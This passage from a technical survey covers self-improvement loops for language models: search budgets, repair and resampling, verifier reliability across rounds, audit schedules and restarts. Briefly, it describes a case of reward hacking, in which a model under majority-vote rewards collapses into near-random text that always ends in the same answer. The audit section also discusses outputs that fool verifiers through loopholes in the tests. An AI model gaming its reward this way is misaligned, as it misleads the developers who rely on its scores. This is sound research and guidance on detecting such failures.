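Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer (2025), in *Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis*, compared more search with more training. They used ARC, a set of puzzles in which a few pairs of coloured grids illustrate a hidden rule. The model has to write a Python program that applies the rule to a new grid. Their system, SOAR, runs each round as follows:

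1. The model writes 3,000 programs per puzzle, and Python runs them on the example grids.
2. The model makes 3,000 attempts to repair programs, with their incorrect outputs in the prompt. The search favours programs that fit more of the examples but also tries neglected ones.
3. The loop relabels failed programs. A program that gives the wrong grids is still a correct answer to a different puzzle, the one whose solution is those grids.
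4. Fine-tuning starts from the original model and uses up to 50 relabelled programs and 50 successful repairs per puzzle.

Without training, a 7B model's score levelled off after about 5,200 attempts per puzzle. One round of training raised that ceiling, and later rounds raised it again. The trained model also did far better than the untrained model given 12,600 attempts, which take as much computation as two searches of 6,000 plus the fine-tuning between them. Fine-tuning took only about 5% of the computation.

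The paper plots the score after each round without listing the numbers, but it gives the total gains. Over four rounds, the share of training puzzles solved rose by 27 points for the 7B model, 24 for 14B, 20 for 32B, 19 for 72B and 22 for the 123B Mistral-Large-2. These gains overstate the improvement in general ability, because the models trained on correct programs for the same puzzles. Gains on the 400 test puzzles were smaller, even when the team trained on pooled data from all five models:

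| Model | Search only | Trained on its own data | Trained on pooled data | After two more rounds on the test puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 14.3% | 19.9% | 33.0% | 36.3% |
| 14B | 19.9% | 24.5% | 39.1% | 42.8% |
| 32B | 25.3% | 28.0% | 41.1% | 44.4% |
| 72B | 25.6% | 34.6% | 39.8% | 44.9% |
| 123B | 26.3% | 28.5% | 40.1% | 45.5% |

A model's own data added 2 to 9 points, and data pooled from several models added another 5 to 15. The pooled set also covered more rounds, so the variety of models may not explain the whole difference. A developer with only one model can expect gains closer to the lower range. In the last two rounds, selecting programs by how well they fitted the examples, without using answers to the test puzzles, added 3 to 5 points.

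Relabelling helped, but less than training on correct programs did. With 3,000 samples per puzzle, the 14B model solved 29.3% of the training puzzles before fine-tuning, 34.7% after training on correct programs alone, and 36.5%, or seven more puzzles, after training on a relabelled mix of the best and worst programs. Relabelling may also have helped preserve variety, since programs for unsolved puzzles stopped growing more alike after the first round, while those for solved puzzles continued to. The gains still shrank over time, and Pourcel and colleagues suspect that too little variety remained.

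An attempt to apply SOAR to ARC-AGI-2, the harder successor to ARC-AGI-1, gave weak results. In *Solving ARC Prize Tasks by Writing Python Code*, Trelis reports finding correct programs for only 50 of the 137 hardest training puzzles, and suggests that the results may have been weak because there were too few solutions to hard puzzles.

### rStar-Math: tree search with a retrained scorer

Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *rStar-Math*, ran four rounds on 747,000 mathematics problems with known answers. Their search builds solutions one step at a time. The model proposes several next steps, each with Python code, and the search discards any step whose code fails to run. To choose among the rest, it computes

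$$\text{score}(s)=Q(s)+c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N_{\text{parent}}}{N(s)}}$$

Here $N(s)$ is the number of times the search has visited step $s$, $N_{\text{parent}}$ is the same count for the step before it, and $c$ is a constant. $Q(s)$ is the average result of the visits to $s$, where a visit counts as +1 if the solution ended in the right answer and −1 if it did not. With $c=1$, a step that succeeded in 8 of 10 visits scores 1.10 and an alternative that succeeded in 1 of 2 scores 1.11, so the search tries the less explored step next.

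For each solved problem, the two correct solutions with the highest average $Q$ become training data. A second 7B model, the step scorer, also learns from the search trees to score steps with high $Q$ above steps with low $Q$. From round three on, the scorer provides an initial estimate of each step's $Q$ before the search visits it.

| Round | Training problems solved | Olympiad-level problems solved | MATH score, solver alone | MATH score, with search |
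|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 58.8% | – |
| 1 | 60.2% | 21.0% | 69.6% | 75.2% |
| 2 | 66.6% | 56.0% | 73.6% | 86.6% |
| 3 | 77.9% | 62.2% | 75.8% | 87.0% |
| 4 | 90.3% | 80.6% | 78.4% | 89.4% |

In the first round, the solver trained on data generated by DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, a 236B model, so its largest gain came from imitating a much bigger model, not from self-improvement. The next three rounds used the solver's own data and added 8.8 points. In round three, the solver passed the bigger model's score of 75.3%.

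The experiments only partly separate the effect of search from the effect of scoring. In one test, Guan and colleagues kept the round-one solver and changed only the scorer. Its score with search rose from 75.2% with the first scorer to 84.1%, 85.2% and 87.0% with the later ones. Replacing the solver with the round-four version added just 2.4 points. Better scoring therefore accounts for most of the gain at test time, but the later scorers had learned from searches by stronger solvers. No run kept the scorer fixed while the solver and the search improved.

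Another test used the same round-three solver to produce training data in three ways. Fine-tuning the base model on randomly chosen correct solutions gave 72.4% on MATH. Using the best of 32 samples, as ranked by a scorer for whole solutions, gave 73.4%, and using tree search gave 78.4%. That 5-point lead reflects the combined effect of the tree, the step scorer and a larger budget for hard problems. The cleanest comparison kept the solver and tree search the same and varied how the scorer was trained. Training it on pairs of steps gave 89.4%, against 88.2% for training it to predict $Q$ directly, a difference of six problems out of 500.

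In round four, the team concentrated the search on problems still unsolved after 16 passes, giving them 64 more, then 128 if necessary. Coverage of Olympiad-level problems rose by 18 points, though a stronger solver and scorer also contributed. The team then read 20 of the remaining problems, found that the answer key was wrong for 19 of them, and stopped.

### Sampling, repair and revision

A loop can spend extra attempts on fresh samples or on fixing failed ones. Arimbur (2026), in *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, gave seven models up to four chances to repair each failed program, with the error message in the prompt. On each of two programming tests, the first two repairs brought 76% to 95% of the total gain. Adding up the seven models' results on HumanEval shows how quickly the cost rises:

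| Repair | Programs still failing | Fixed | Attempts per fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 229 | 78 | 2.9 |
| Second | 151 | 21 | 7.2 |
| Third | 130 | 16 | 8.1 |
| Fourth | 114 | 4 | 28.5 |

Models repair programs more often when the error message shows what went wrong. On HumanEval, they repaired about 77% of programs that used an undefined name, but only 45% of those that ran and gave a wrong result, where the message gives little information about the cause.

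Arimbur also compared one attempt followed by up to four repairs with five independent samples. Llama 3.3 70B solved 93.3% with repair and 90.9% with sampling, while Llama 3.1 8B solved 76.8% with repair and 79.9% with sampling. Of the other two models, one did better with repair and the other tied. Repair always used fewer tokens, but that comparison is unfair to sampling because repair stopped at the first success, while sampling always drew all five samples. If 80% of the 70B model's first samples passed, stopping at the first success would have cut sampling's total from 231,000 tokens to roughly 83,000 or fewer, below the 112,000 that repair used.

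SOAR provides a fairer test because both versions had 6,000 attempts per puzzle. Using half of them for repairs raised the untrained models' scores by 6 to 12 points over sampling alone. Repairs also made useful training data. When the 14B model trained only on successful repairs, the share of puzzles it solved by fresh sampling rose from 29.7% to 39.2%, more than when it trained on sampled programs. However, Trelis could not get repair to beat extra sampling on ARC-AGI-2.

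Revision without outside feedback is a poor use of compute. Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, had five models either revise their first answer or answer again without seeing it. On a four-option mathematics test, four models showed no significant difference and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did worse with revision. Revising up to five times added almost nothing after the first pass. On a test of reasoning about time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved significantly, from 53.0% to 54.8%, although the paper's text says no model did. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2 both lost accuracy when they revised their answers to the mathematics test.

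Telling a model that its answer is wrong helps, but often not enough for the model to correct it. Tao and colleagues tried this on the four-option test, where a random guess among the other three options is right 33% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 corrected 41% of its wrong answers and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 37%, while Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large corrected only 17%. When an answer key shows only that an answer is wrong, sampling a new answer is therefore a safer default than asking the model to repair the old one. A traceback or a failed test case gives the model more information, which justifies one or two repair attempts before sampling again.

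### When to raise the budget

The number to watch is the cost of each newly solved problem. Suppose 1,000 problems remain unsolved after a first pass. The model has a 1% chance per attempt on 200 of them and a 0.1% chance on 300. It can never solve the other 500, because the answer key is wrong or the problem is out of reach. Doubling the attempts at each stage, on unsolved problems only, would give:

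| Extra attempts per unsolved problem | Newly solved | Attempts per newly solved problem |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 113 | 560 |
| 128 | 110 | 1,030 |
| 256 | 83 | 2,400 |
| 512 | 79 | 4,500 |
| 1,024 | 74 | 8,600 |

Most of the attempts in the later stages go to the 500 impossible problems. Without them, the last stage would take about 1,600 attempts per newly solved problem instead of 8,600. Reading a sample of the unsolved problems, as rStar-Math did, is therefore worth doing before the stages that take the most attempts.

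A rule for spending the budget could run as follows:

1. Give every problem the same small budget, such as 16 or 64 attempts. Stop early on a problem that already has enough distinct solutions. SOAR stopped each phase of its search after 100 programs that fitted all of a puzzle's examples.
2. Double the attempts on unsolved problems only. After each stage, record the number newly solved and the cost in tokens or GPU-hours, including the cost of checking.
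3. Before each large increase, read about 20 of the leftovers and remove any groups of problems with faulty answers. Audit some of the newly accepted solutions too, since a rare success on a hard problem is more likely to be a verifier's mistake.
4. Stop when a newly solved problem costs more than it is worth. The price of a human-written solution is a useful limit.
5. Train on the results, then run the old and new models on the same random sample of leftovers with equal budgets. If the new model doesn't solve them more cheaply, training has not improved the search, and a larger budget next round will mostly buy isolated solutions.

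## Keeping the verifier reliable as the model improves

A harder search needs a more reliable verifier, but repeated rounds of self-improvement can make a verifier less reliable. A verifier that works well in round one can fail by round five, even if it hasn't changed, because training has changed the model whose outputs it judges.

### The generation-verification gap

*Mind the Gap* defines the generation-verification gap for a generator $f$ and a verifier $g$ as

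$$\mathrm{gap}(f,g)=J(f_g)-J(f)$$

where $J(f)$ is the average accuracy of the generator's outputs and $J(f_g)$ is their accuracy after filtering or reweighting by the verifier's scores. If training reproduces the filtered outputs with a loss in accuracy of at most $\varepsilon$, the round improves the model by at least the gap minus $\varepsilon$.

The gap tends to shrink as the model improves, even if the verifier stays equally good. Suppose it always accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones:

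| Accuracy before filtering | Accuracy after filtering | Gap | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 82% | 22 points | 55% |
| 95% | 98% | 3 points | 66% |

The relative gap divides the gap on each problem by the room left for improvement. It is the better measure for comparing strong and weak models.

To measure both, the team had base models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families write 128 answers to each problem and then judge their own answers. On mathematics, the relative gap grew steadily with pretraining compute, provided that the models wrote out their reasoning and gave a score from 1 to 10. The absolute gap did not. The smallest models had no gap with most judging methods. When the team paired different models, a larger verifier widened the gap and a stronger generator narrowed it, because a stronger generator's mistakes are harder to detect. If a loop keeps its verifier frozen,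 the gap therefore narrows each round as the generator improves.

Some tasks have almost no gap. On factual questions, filtering added less than a point for every Qwen-2 model tested, although the largest answered 41% correctly. A model that doesn't know a fact usually can't recognise it either. On Sudoku, only the largest models benefited, even though checking a grid is much easier than filling it in. Qwen-2-72B solved 8.8% of four-by-four puzzles and gained 17 points from filtering, while the versions with 7 billion parameters or fewer gained nothing.

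On GSM8K, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. A simpler check, which used the probability the model gave to the word "Correct", stopped helping after one round. The 7B and 14B models improved by more than the gap in the first round, but only because they had learned the required answer format. Rising accuracy can therefore overstate the verifier's contribution.

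Combining checks helped. Keeping only answers that passed three different checks raised the gap for Qwen-2-72B to 3.7 points, from 2.5 with the best single check. The checks' results were only weakly correlated, so each caught mistakes that the others missed. The best acceptance thresholds were also similar across model sizes, so a developer can tune them on a small model first.

### How a verifier's bias sets the end point

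A loop with an outside verifier takes in new information every round, unlike plain retraining. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) analyzes the effect of small errors in that information.

In the simplest case, a model estimates the average of a bell curve with variance 1 from $n_0$ real measurements. It generates new measurements around its estimate, and the verifier keeps those that fall between $a$ and $b$. The average of the kept values becomes the next estimate. If the sample size keeps growing, the estimate settles at $(a+b)/2$, the centre of the verifier's interval, wherever the true average lies.

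Let $c$ be the distance between that centre and the true average, which is the verifier's bias. With very large generated samples and a starting estimate near the centre, the expected squared error after $t$ rounds is approximately

$$E_t\approx\frac{\rho^{2t}}{n_0}+c^2(1-\rho^t)^2$$

Here $\rho$ is the variance of a bell curve cut off at the edges of the interval, and it is always below 1. The first term is the sampling error in the original data, which filtering reduces every round. The second is the verifier's bias, which gradually enters the model.

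Suppose there are 100 real measurements. A lenient verifier keeps values within 2 of its centre ($\rho=0.77$), and a strict one keeps values within 1 ($\rho=0.29$). The table gives the error as a multiple of its starting value:

| Round | Bias 0.05, lenient | Bias 0.05, strict | Bias 0.2, lenient | Bias 0.2, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.21 | 0.80 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 1.0 | 3.4 |
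| 4 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 1.8 | 3.9 |
| 6 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 3.4 | 4.0 |
| Limit | 0.25 | 0.25 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

With the small bias, the error falls to a fifth of its starting value and then rises slightly. With the larger bias, the lenient verifier's gain from round one is gone by round two, and the error ends at four times its starting value. A stricter verifier changes how fast the model reaches the end point but not the end point itself, so adjusting the acceptance threshold, as B-STaR does, can't remove this kind of bias.

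The interval also needs both an upper and a lower bound. Yi and colleagues prove that if the verifier rejects only values that are too high, the estimate drifts downwards without limit. Similarly, a grader that always prefers the longer of two answers could keep pushing a language model towards longer answers.

The same result holds for linear regression, where the model's weights converge to the ones the verifier scores as most plausible. Even with a perfect verifier, convergence takes several rounds, because one round of filtering removes only part of the original error.

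### Forty rounds with handwritten digits

Yi and colleagues tested the theory on a variational autoencoder that generates handwritten digits. They trained it on only 500 real images. In each of 40 rounds, the model generated new digits, a second network scored how real each one looked, and the top-scoring 10% for each digit became the training data for the next round.

Filtering improved the images quickly, and then the gains levelled off. The best model scored 21.17 on a standard measure of the distance between generated and real images, where lower is better. A model trained on all 60,000 real images scored 17.56. Without filtering, quality deteriorated severely. However, the best verifier was also trained on all 60,000 real images, so the loop drew on far more than 500. With verifiers trained on fewer real images, quality plateaued early or declined.

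In separate runs of 50 rounds, a second measure, of how well the model accounts for real test images, improved for the first 10 to 15 rounds and then worsened. The images still kept looking sharper, because the verifier rewarded a realistic appearance. Runs with more generated images improved faster at first but ended at about the same level.

The third experiment used SmolLM2-135M, a very small language model, to summarise news articles. In each of 15 rounds, the loop kept the top eighth of summaries, ranked by how many words they shared with human-written ones. The score on new articles rose and then levelled off, while training on unfiltered summaries brought no clear gain. The verifier was nearly ideal because it could compare against human summaries and used the same measure as the final test, so the experiment does not test the effect of a biased verifier.

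### Random mistakes do less harm than consistent ones

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, studied a single round of retraining and found that a verifier can be very inaccurate and still help. They trained a transformer on 200,000 examples to compute the eigenvalues of small matrices. The transformer came within 1% of the right values for 20% of matrices. They then used it to generate up to 10 million examples and trained new models on them from scratch.

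Feng and colleagues found that without a filter, even 10 million examples produced a model worse than the one that had generated them, while a perfect filter nearly doubled accuracy. They also tried filters that kept every correct example and a random share of the wrong ones. With 10 million examples, the new model beat the old one once the filter rejected a little under half of the wrong examples.

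The generator could not have done this filtering by itself. For 60% of matrices, at least one of its 50 most probable answers was right, but the answer it ranked first was right for only 19%.

Their theory covers the simpler case of sorting items into two classes. If the verifier accepts a share $\phi$ of correct labels and a share $\psi$ of wrong ones, training succeeds as long as the generator's error rate is below

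$$p_\star=\frac{1}{1+\psi/\phi}$$

$p_\star$ is the generator error rate at which half of the accepted labels are right. A verifier that accepts 95% of correct labels and 20% of wrong ones has $p_\star=0.83$, so it works even with a generator that is wrong 80% of the time. With unlimited data, accuracy jumps from 0% to 100% as the error rate falls below $p_\star$. On real tasks accuracy changes more gradually, but $p_\star$ still closely tracked the final results in all of the experiments, and measuring it requires no training.

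These results look more optimistic than those of Yi and colleagues, mainly because the two teams studied different kinds of mistakes. The wrong eigenvalues passed the filter at random, so the new model had no consistent wrong rule to learn from them. A biased verifier, by contrast, accepts the same kind of mistake every time, and each round makes that mistake more common. So the type of error an audit finds matters as much as the error rate.

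A stronger model is not always a better verifier either. In a test on news summaries, Feng and colleagues had Llama-3 select the Llama-2 summaries it found most probable. Llama-3 wrote better summaries than Llama-2, but its choices were about as useful as random ones. Llama-2's choices worked better and produced a model that beat the original. The models were not asked to judge quality, which may explain why the result differs from *Mind the Gap*, where larger verifiers did better. A developer should test a candidate verifier on the outputs it will have to judge.

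### Majority voting and its collapse

A loop without known correct answers can reward agreement with the model's most common answer, as R-Zero does, but training then reinforces that answer even when it is wrong.

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* tested this reward with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, drawing 32 answers to each problem. At its peak, average accuracy on three competition tests was roughly double its starting value, and with two of the three training sets it matched the accuracy from training on the true answers. With the third, a harder set of 17,398 problems called DAPO, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps at about three quarters of the accuracy that training on the true answers eventually reached. It then collapsed, with the model writing nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question.

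That behaviour earns the highest possible reward because identical answers always agree. The reward never depended directly on correctness, so once the model learned the behaviour, nothing in the loop could correct it.

The team tried three remedies:

- **Early stopping.** They held out 1% of DAPO, about 174 problems, with true answers. Accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every test set, so this small sample was enough to find a good stopping point.
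- **Fixed labels.** They took the majority answers from the base model once and never updated them. Training became much more stable and reached a similar accuracy.
- **Easier problems.** They trained on the easiest third of DAPO. The model kept improving over three passes through the data, to about the level of training with true answers on the full set. Choosing problems on which the model's answers already agreed worked too, and that needs no answer key.

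Fixed labels remove the circularity because the model can no longer change its own target. They also preserve every mistake in the base model's majority answers, which limits how far the loop can improve the model. Easier problems produce fewer wrong majorities, but the paper describes this as delaying the collapse rather than preventing it. Early stopping is the only one of the three that checks the model against outside information, and it adds little enough overhead to use with either of the others.

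### Training the verifier on an answer key

The verifier can also train on each round's solutions, which include the current model's mistakes. *V-STaR* (2024) is an early example for mathematics and programming. The generator trains on its correct solutions, as in STaR, and a separate verifier trains on correct and incorrect ones. Both also train on data from earlier rounds. *V-STaR* trained the verifier with DPO, which worked better than the usual method of teaching a model to predict whether a solution is correct. It outperformed earlier self-improvement loops and earlier trained verifiers.

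*V-STaR* avoids circularity by using an outside check, rather than the verifier itself, to label the verifier's training data. The check determines which solutions are correct, and the verifier learns to predict the result. This restricts the method to problems for which such a check exists. The verifier is useful mainly for ranking several candidate solutions to new problems.

### J-Zero: a judge that learns from how answers were produced

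Open-ended tasks, such as writing and giving advice, have no answer key. Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *J-Zero*, train a judge for them alongside a proposer and a solver. In each round, the proposer learns to write tasks on which the solver scores poorly, and the solver learns to score well on them. Then the judge trains on pairs of answers in which one should be better because of how the system produced it:

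- **Role pairs** compare the solver's answer with the proposer's answer to the same task. The solver's counts as better, because only the solver has practised answering.
- **Amplification pairs** compare two answers based on the solver's work. For one, the proposer splits the task into three to five parts, the solver answers each, and the proposer combines the results. This counts as better than the solver's direct answer.

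The judge $J$ learns to score the better answer $y^+$ above the worse one $y^-$ by minimising

$$-\log\sigma\big(J(x,y^+)-J(x,y^-)\big)$$

where $x$ is the task and $\sigma$ converts the difference in scores into a probability. The judge's own scores never determine which answer counts as better.

With Qwen3-4B-Base, the full system improved in each of its ten rounds. With a frozen judge, it kept pace for about three rounds and then levelled off. The final scores were:

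| Version | Tasks with checkable answers | Open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 44.9 | 9.6 |
| R-Zero | 49.6 | 12.7 |
| Frozen judge | 52.7 | 16.4 |
| No amplification pairs | 53.2 | 18.7 |
| No role pairs | 53.7 | 19.6 |
| Full J-Zero | 54.4 | 20.8 |

Most of the improvement came without updating the judge. Training the judge added 1.7 of the 9.5 points gained on checkable tasks and 4.4 of the 11.2 gained on open-ended ones. With Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the whole system gained only 1.9 points on checkable tasks and 0.4 on open-ended ones. Other language models graded all three open-ended tests, two by comparison with another model's answers and one against marking criteria, so some of the open-ended gain may reflect preferences that AI graders share.

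Chu and colleagues checked the pairs with an outside model, Claude Opus 4.8. It agreed with 88% of the role pairs in round one and about 66% later, as the tasks became too hard for either model to answer well. It agreed with only 21% of the amplification pairs in round one, but with more than half in round four and 70% to 80% later. The judge trained on equal numbers of both kinds, so the outside model agreed with only about 55% of its training labels in round one. Leaving out amplification pairs until they pass such a check seems sensible, though the paper does not test it.

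J-Zero only partly avoids circularity. It begins with a judge that others had already trained on preference data, so human preferences enter the loop at the start. If the judge overrates confident or elaborate writing, the loop could also strengthen that bias, because the solver learns to produce answers the judge rates highly, and role pairs then train the judge to prefer the solver's answers.

One result suggests this did not happen on a large scale. Accuracy on an independent test of judges rose from 85% to 90% on pairs where the better answer had the plainer style. In self-play on Lean proofs, by contrast, the Guide could stay frozen for 200 rounds, partly because Lean still checked every proof.

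### Several models as one another's verifier

Different models make different mistakes, so their combined answer may be more reliable than any one model's. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* builds a loop on this idea with three small models from different families. They answer each question in turn, and each sees the earlier answers. The last answer, $y_N$, serves as the reference. For every earlier answer $y_i$, the method measures how much it helps its own author predict the reference:

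$$r_i=\log p(y_N\mid x,y_i)-\log p(y_N\mid x)$$

Each model then trains on its own answer, weighted by $\sigma(-r_i/3)$, so an answer with $r_i=3$ gets a weight of 0.27 and one with $r_i=-3$ gets 0.73. The order of the models changes after every pass through the data.

After five passes, accuracy had risen by an average of 2.2 to 4.3 points on three mathematics tests, and the gains were levelling off. The largest gap between each model and its best available verifier had shrunk by 26% to 40%. The method did better than training on majority answers in every comparison, though often by only one to three points. The models trained on the test questions themselves, without the answers, so the results are weak evidence of how they would do on new questions.

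It is also unclear why the method works. According to the paper, the weighting corrects answers that disagree with the group. But the loss trains each model to repeat its own answer and gives the largest weights to answers that point away from the reference, which should reinforce disagreement.

The paper's theory assumes that the group's signal starts stronger than every model and never gets weaker. Its equations then imply that every model eventually reaches perfect accuracy, which doesn't fit a plateau after a few points. A group also isn't always better than its best member. Before training, a majority vote among the three models scored 25.8% on MATH problems, while Qwen2.5-1.5B alone scored 32.6%.

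Using several models reduces circularity only where their mistakes differ. If they share a mistake, the reference will contain it too, and no part of the loop can detect it.

### A schedule for auditing accepted outputs

No study has established how often to audit a verifier. The schedule below is a reasonable starting point for a loop with a trained or self-generated verifier. In online reinforcement learning, 50 to 100 steps can count as one round.

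| When | What to grade | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Before round one | 200 outputs from the starting model | Choose between possible verifiers |
| Every round | 100 random accepted outputs and 50 random rejected ones | Estimate both kinds of error |
| Every round | 10 to 20 each of the longest accepted outputs, the highest-scoring ones and the first solutions to hard problems | Find new ways to fool the verifier |
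| Every third round | 300 random accepted outputs | Detect a slow decline |
| Before replacing the verifier | 100 recent outputs, scored by the old and new versions | Confirm that the new one is better |

The audit has to include rejected outputs to show whether the verifier is discarding rare correct solutions. Suppose the verifier accepts 60% of all outputs, and the audit finds that 90% of the accepted ones and 30% of the rejected ones are right. Then 66% of all outputs are right (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3). The verifier accepts 82% of right outputs and 18% of wrong ones, and the generation-verification gap is 90 − 66 = 24 points. If that gap approaches zero, more rounds with the same verifier are unlikely to help.

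Samples of 100 outputs can reveal only large changes in the verifier's accuracy. A fall from 90% to 80% between two rounds is about twice the standard error of the difference, while clearly detecting a fall from 95% to 90% takes about 300 outputs per sample. Even if the verifier judges all 100 outputs correctly, its true error rate could be as high as 3%. Outputs chosen for being risky need a separate record, because including them would make the verifier look worse than it is.

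The graders should not see the verifier's decisions. A stronger model can grade first, and a person can then check every case where that model disagrees with the verifier and about 20 where the two agree. A program can also count how often the same final answer appears across unrelated problems, which would have revealed the collapse under majority voting almost immediately.

For each wrong output that the verifier accepted, the grader should write down why it passed. Unrelated mistakes are tolerable if the error rate stays low. If several mistakes share a cause, such as a confident tone or a loophole in the tests, the developer should pause the loop even if the overall rate looks acceptable. After repairing the verifier, the developer should use it to recheck all the stored data.

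## Restarting from the base model or an earlier checkpoint

A loop can stall even with a sound verifier and suitable problems, because training has changed the model in unhelpful ways. The model may have drifted from the base model, lost its variety or learned from faulty data in an early round. Returning part of the system to an earlier state can undo some of this. Papers use "restart" and "reset" loosely, for operations that have little in common:

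| Operation | What changes | What the loop keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Restart | Training begins again from the base model | The newest model's accepted outputs |
| Reference reset | A copy of the current model becomes the new reference model | The current model's weights |
| Rollback | The weights return to a checkpoint from before the trouble | All progress up to that checkpoint |
| Averaged teacher | A slow-moving average of past models writes the training data | The current model's weights |

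Even a restart keeps most of the gains, because the last round's model writes the solutions that the base model then learns from.

### Restarting compared with continuing

Singh and colleagues compared ReST-EM's restarts with continuing from the last round's model, using a version of PaLM 2 built for code. The two did about equally well on APPS, the training task, but the restarted model did substantially better on HumanEval. That benchmark has only 164 problems, so even a gap of several points would be uncertain. The restarted models also showed no major decline on any of the 23 tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, but the team did not test continued training on those tasks.

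Zeng and colleagues ran three standard loops as comparisons for B-STaR. One restarts every round. Another continues from the last round's weights but clears the optimizer, which stores running averages of recent gradients and uses them to scale each update. The third keeps the weights, the optimizer's averages and the learning-rate schedule. All three trained on MATH problems:

| Model and verifier | Test | Restart | Continue, optimizer cleared | Continue, optimizer kept |
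|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, answer key | MATH | 22.8% | 24.2% | 23.0% |
| Mistral-7B, answer key | GSM8K | 40.5% | 42.8% | 44.0% |
| Mistral-7B, key and process reward model | MATH | 24.2% | 24.4% | 23.2% |
| Mistral-7B, key and process reward model | GSM8K | 46.3% | 46.6% | 46.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, key and process reward model | MATH | 28.2% | 27.2% | 27.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, key and process reward model | GSM8K | 60.2% | 55.3% | 59.7% |

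Continuing did better in the top rows and restarting did better in the bottom rows, but the two groups used different models and different verifiers. Adding the process reward model to Mistral-7B was enough to reduce continuing's lead to a near tie. The MATH differences are within the noise of a 500-problem test.

Only the 4.9-point gap on GSM8K with Llama-3.1-8B stands out. But the loop that kept its optimizer also continued from the last round's weights, and it came within half a point of the restarted one. The low score is therefore weak evidence against continuing in general, since it reflects either one unlucky run or the effect of clearing the optimizer while keeping the weights.

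Koh and colleagues found a much clearer advantage for continuing. They tested restarted and continued versions of two loops on six datasets, and the continued version did better in all twelve comparisons. Across all their experiments, including those with other models, continuing raised average accuracy from 73.6% to 79.0% for one loop and from 67.8% to 78.8% for the other. It also used 16% less computation for the first loop and 38% less for the second. Much of the accuracy gap comes from CLadder, where the restarted loops finished near 53% and the continued ones at 94%.

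Salemi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Enhanced Self-Training for Long-Form Personalized Text Generation*, favour the base model, but they compared two starting points rather than repeated restarts. They trained Gemma 2B to write emails, reviews and other long texts in a particular user's style. A 7B model scored each text by its similarity to the one the user had written. They also fine-tuned a copy of Gemma 2B to summarise the user's preferences before writing, using the 7B model's summaries as examples, and then started a self-training loop from that copy. After one round, it reached only 96% of the score of a loop started from the base model.

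Salemi and colleagues conclude that restarting in every round is more effective, although their comparison covers only one round. The fine-tuned copy was also a poor starting point, averaging 0.391 on the four tasks, slightly below the 0.398 of a copy trained without the summaries. The result supports a narrower rule against building on a checkpoint trained on weak data.

### Why the results disagree

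The amount of data per round explains part of the disagreement. A restarted model learns only from its current training set, while a continued one also keeps what it learned in earlier rounds. In one of Koh and colleagues' loops, the first round trains on 320 examples and each later round on 20% more than the one before. By round ten, a restarted model has trained on about 1,650 examples and a continued one on about 8,300.

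If this matters, the gap should shrink when each round supplies more data. Koh and colleagues' results can be grouped to check this. The averages below leave out CLadder:

| Training data in each round | Restart | Continue |
|---|---|---|
| 320 examples at first, then 20% more each round | 70.4% | 72.2% |
| All correct solutions from two attempts per problem | 65.9% | 72.2% |
| Correct solutions from 11 attempts (restart) or 5 (continue) | 71.7% | 71.0% |

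With many attempts per problem, restarting did as well as continuing. The pattern is clearest on SVAMP, a small set of arithmetic word problems, where the restarted loops scored 57.5% with two attempts per problem, 71.0% with the growing schedule and 75.0% with 11 attempts. The continued loops all scored between 71.5% and 75.0%. The comparison is suggestive but not controlled, because the loops also differed in other ways, such as whether the model saw the answers to problems it had failed.

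CLadder does not fit the pattern, because the restarted loop stayed at 53.4% even with 11 attempts per problem. The task may need more training than a single round provides. But some continued loops also got stuck near that level, so restarting can't be the only cause.

The number of rounds explains less. One of the continued runs peaked as late as round 28 and still scored far higher than its restarted counterpart, whereas restarted models should score higher in long runs if drift steadily damages a continued model. These are peak scores, so they would not show any decline after the peak.

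The choice of test may explain the remaining differences. Koh and colleagues tested only the tasks they trained on, where drift may do no harm. Singh and colleagues saw their difference on a separate test. Zeng and colleagues' loops trained only on MATH, so their GSM8K scores also measure some transfer, but those results are mixed. Restarts plausibly protect other abilities, but the direct evidence comes from one model and one small test.

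### When to restart

Restarting makes sense when the loop has built up a large pool of data and the model has to stay good at other tasks. It is also the most thorough repair after a verifier has accepted bad data. A developer can recheck the pool, remove the faulty examples and train a model that has never seen them, whereas a model that is only trained further keeps whatever it learned from them.

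Continuing from the latest model is the better default when each round brings little data. Zeng and colleagues also argue that constant restarts don't scale to large datasets, particularly when new data arrives in a stream, because every restart has to train on the old data again. This repeated training matters less when sampling takes most of the computation. SOAR restarts every round, and fine-tuning took only about 5% of its total computation.

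A one-round trial can show whether a particular loop should restart from the base model or continue from the current one. The developer trains both models on the same pool of data, then compares them on the target task, pass@k and several unrelated tasks. The base model may need more passes through the data, so each model should train until its validation score stops improving. Giving both the same number of updates would favour the current model, which has already learned much of the pool.

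### How a fixed reference model limits progress

Online reinforcement learning rarely restarts from the base model. It usually limits drift with a penalty, so that training maximises

$$J(\pi)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),\qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

where $J(\pi)$ is the current model's average reward, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence is zero when the two models give every output the same probability, and it grows as they move apart.

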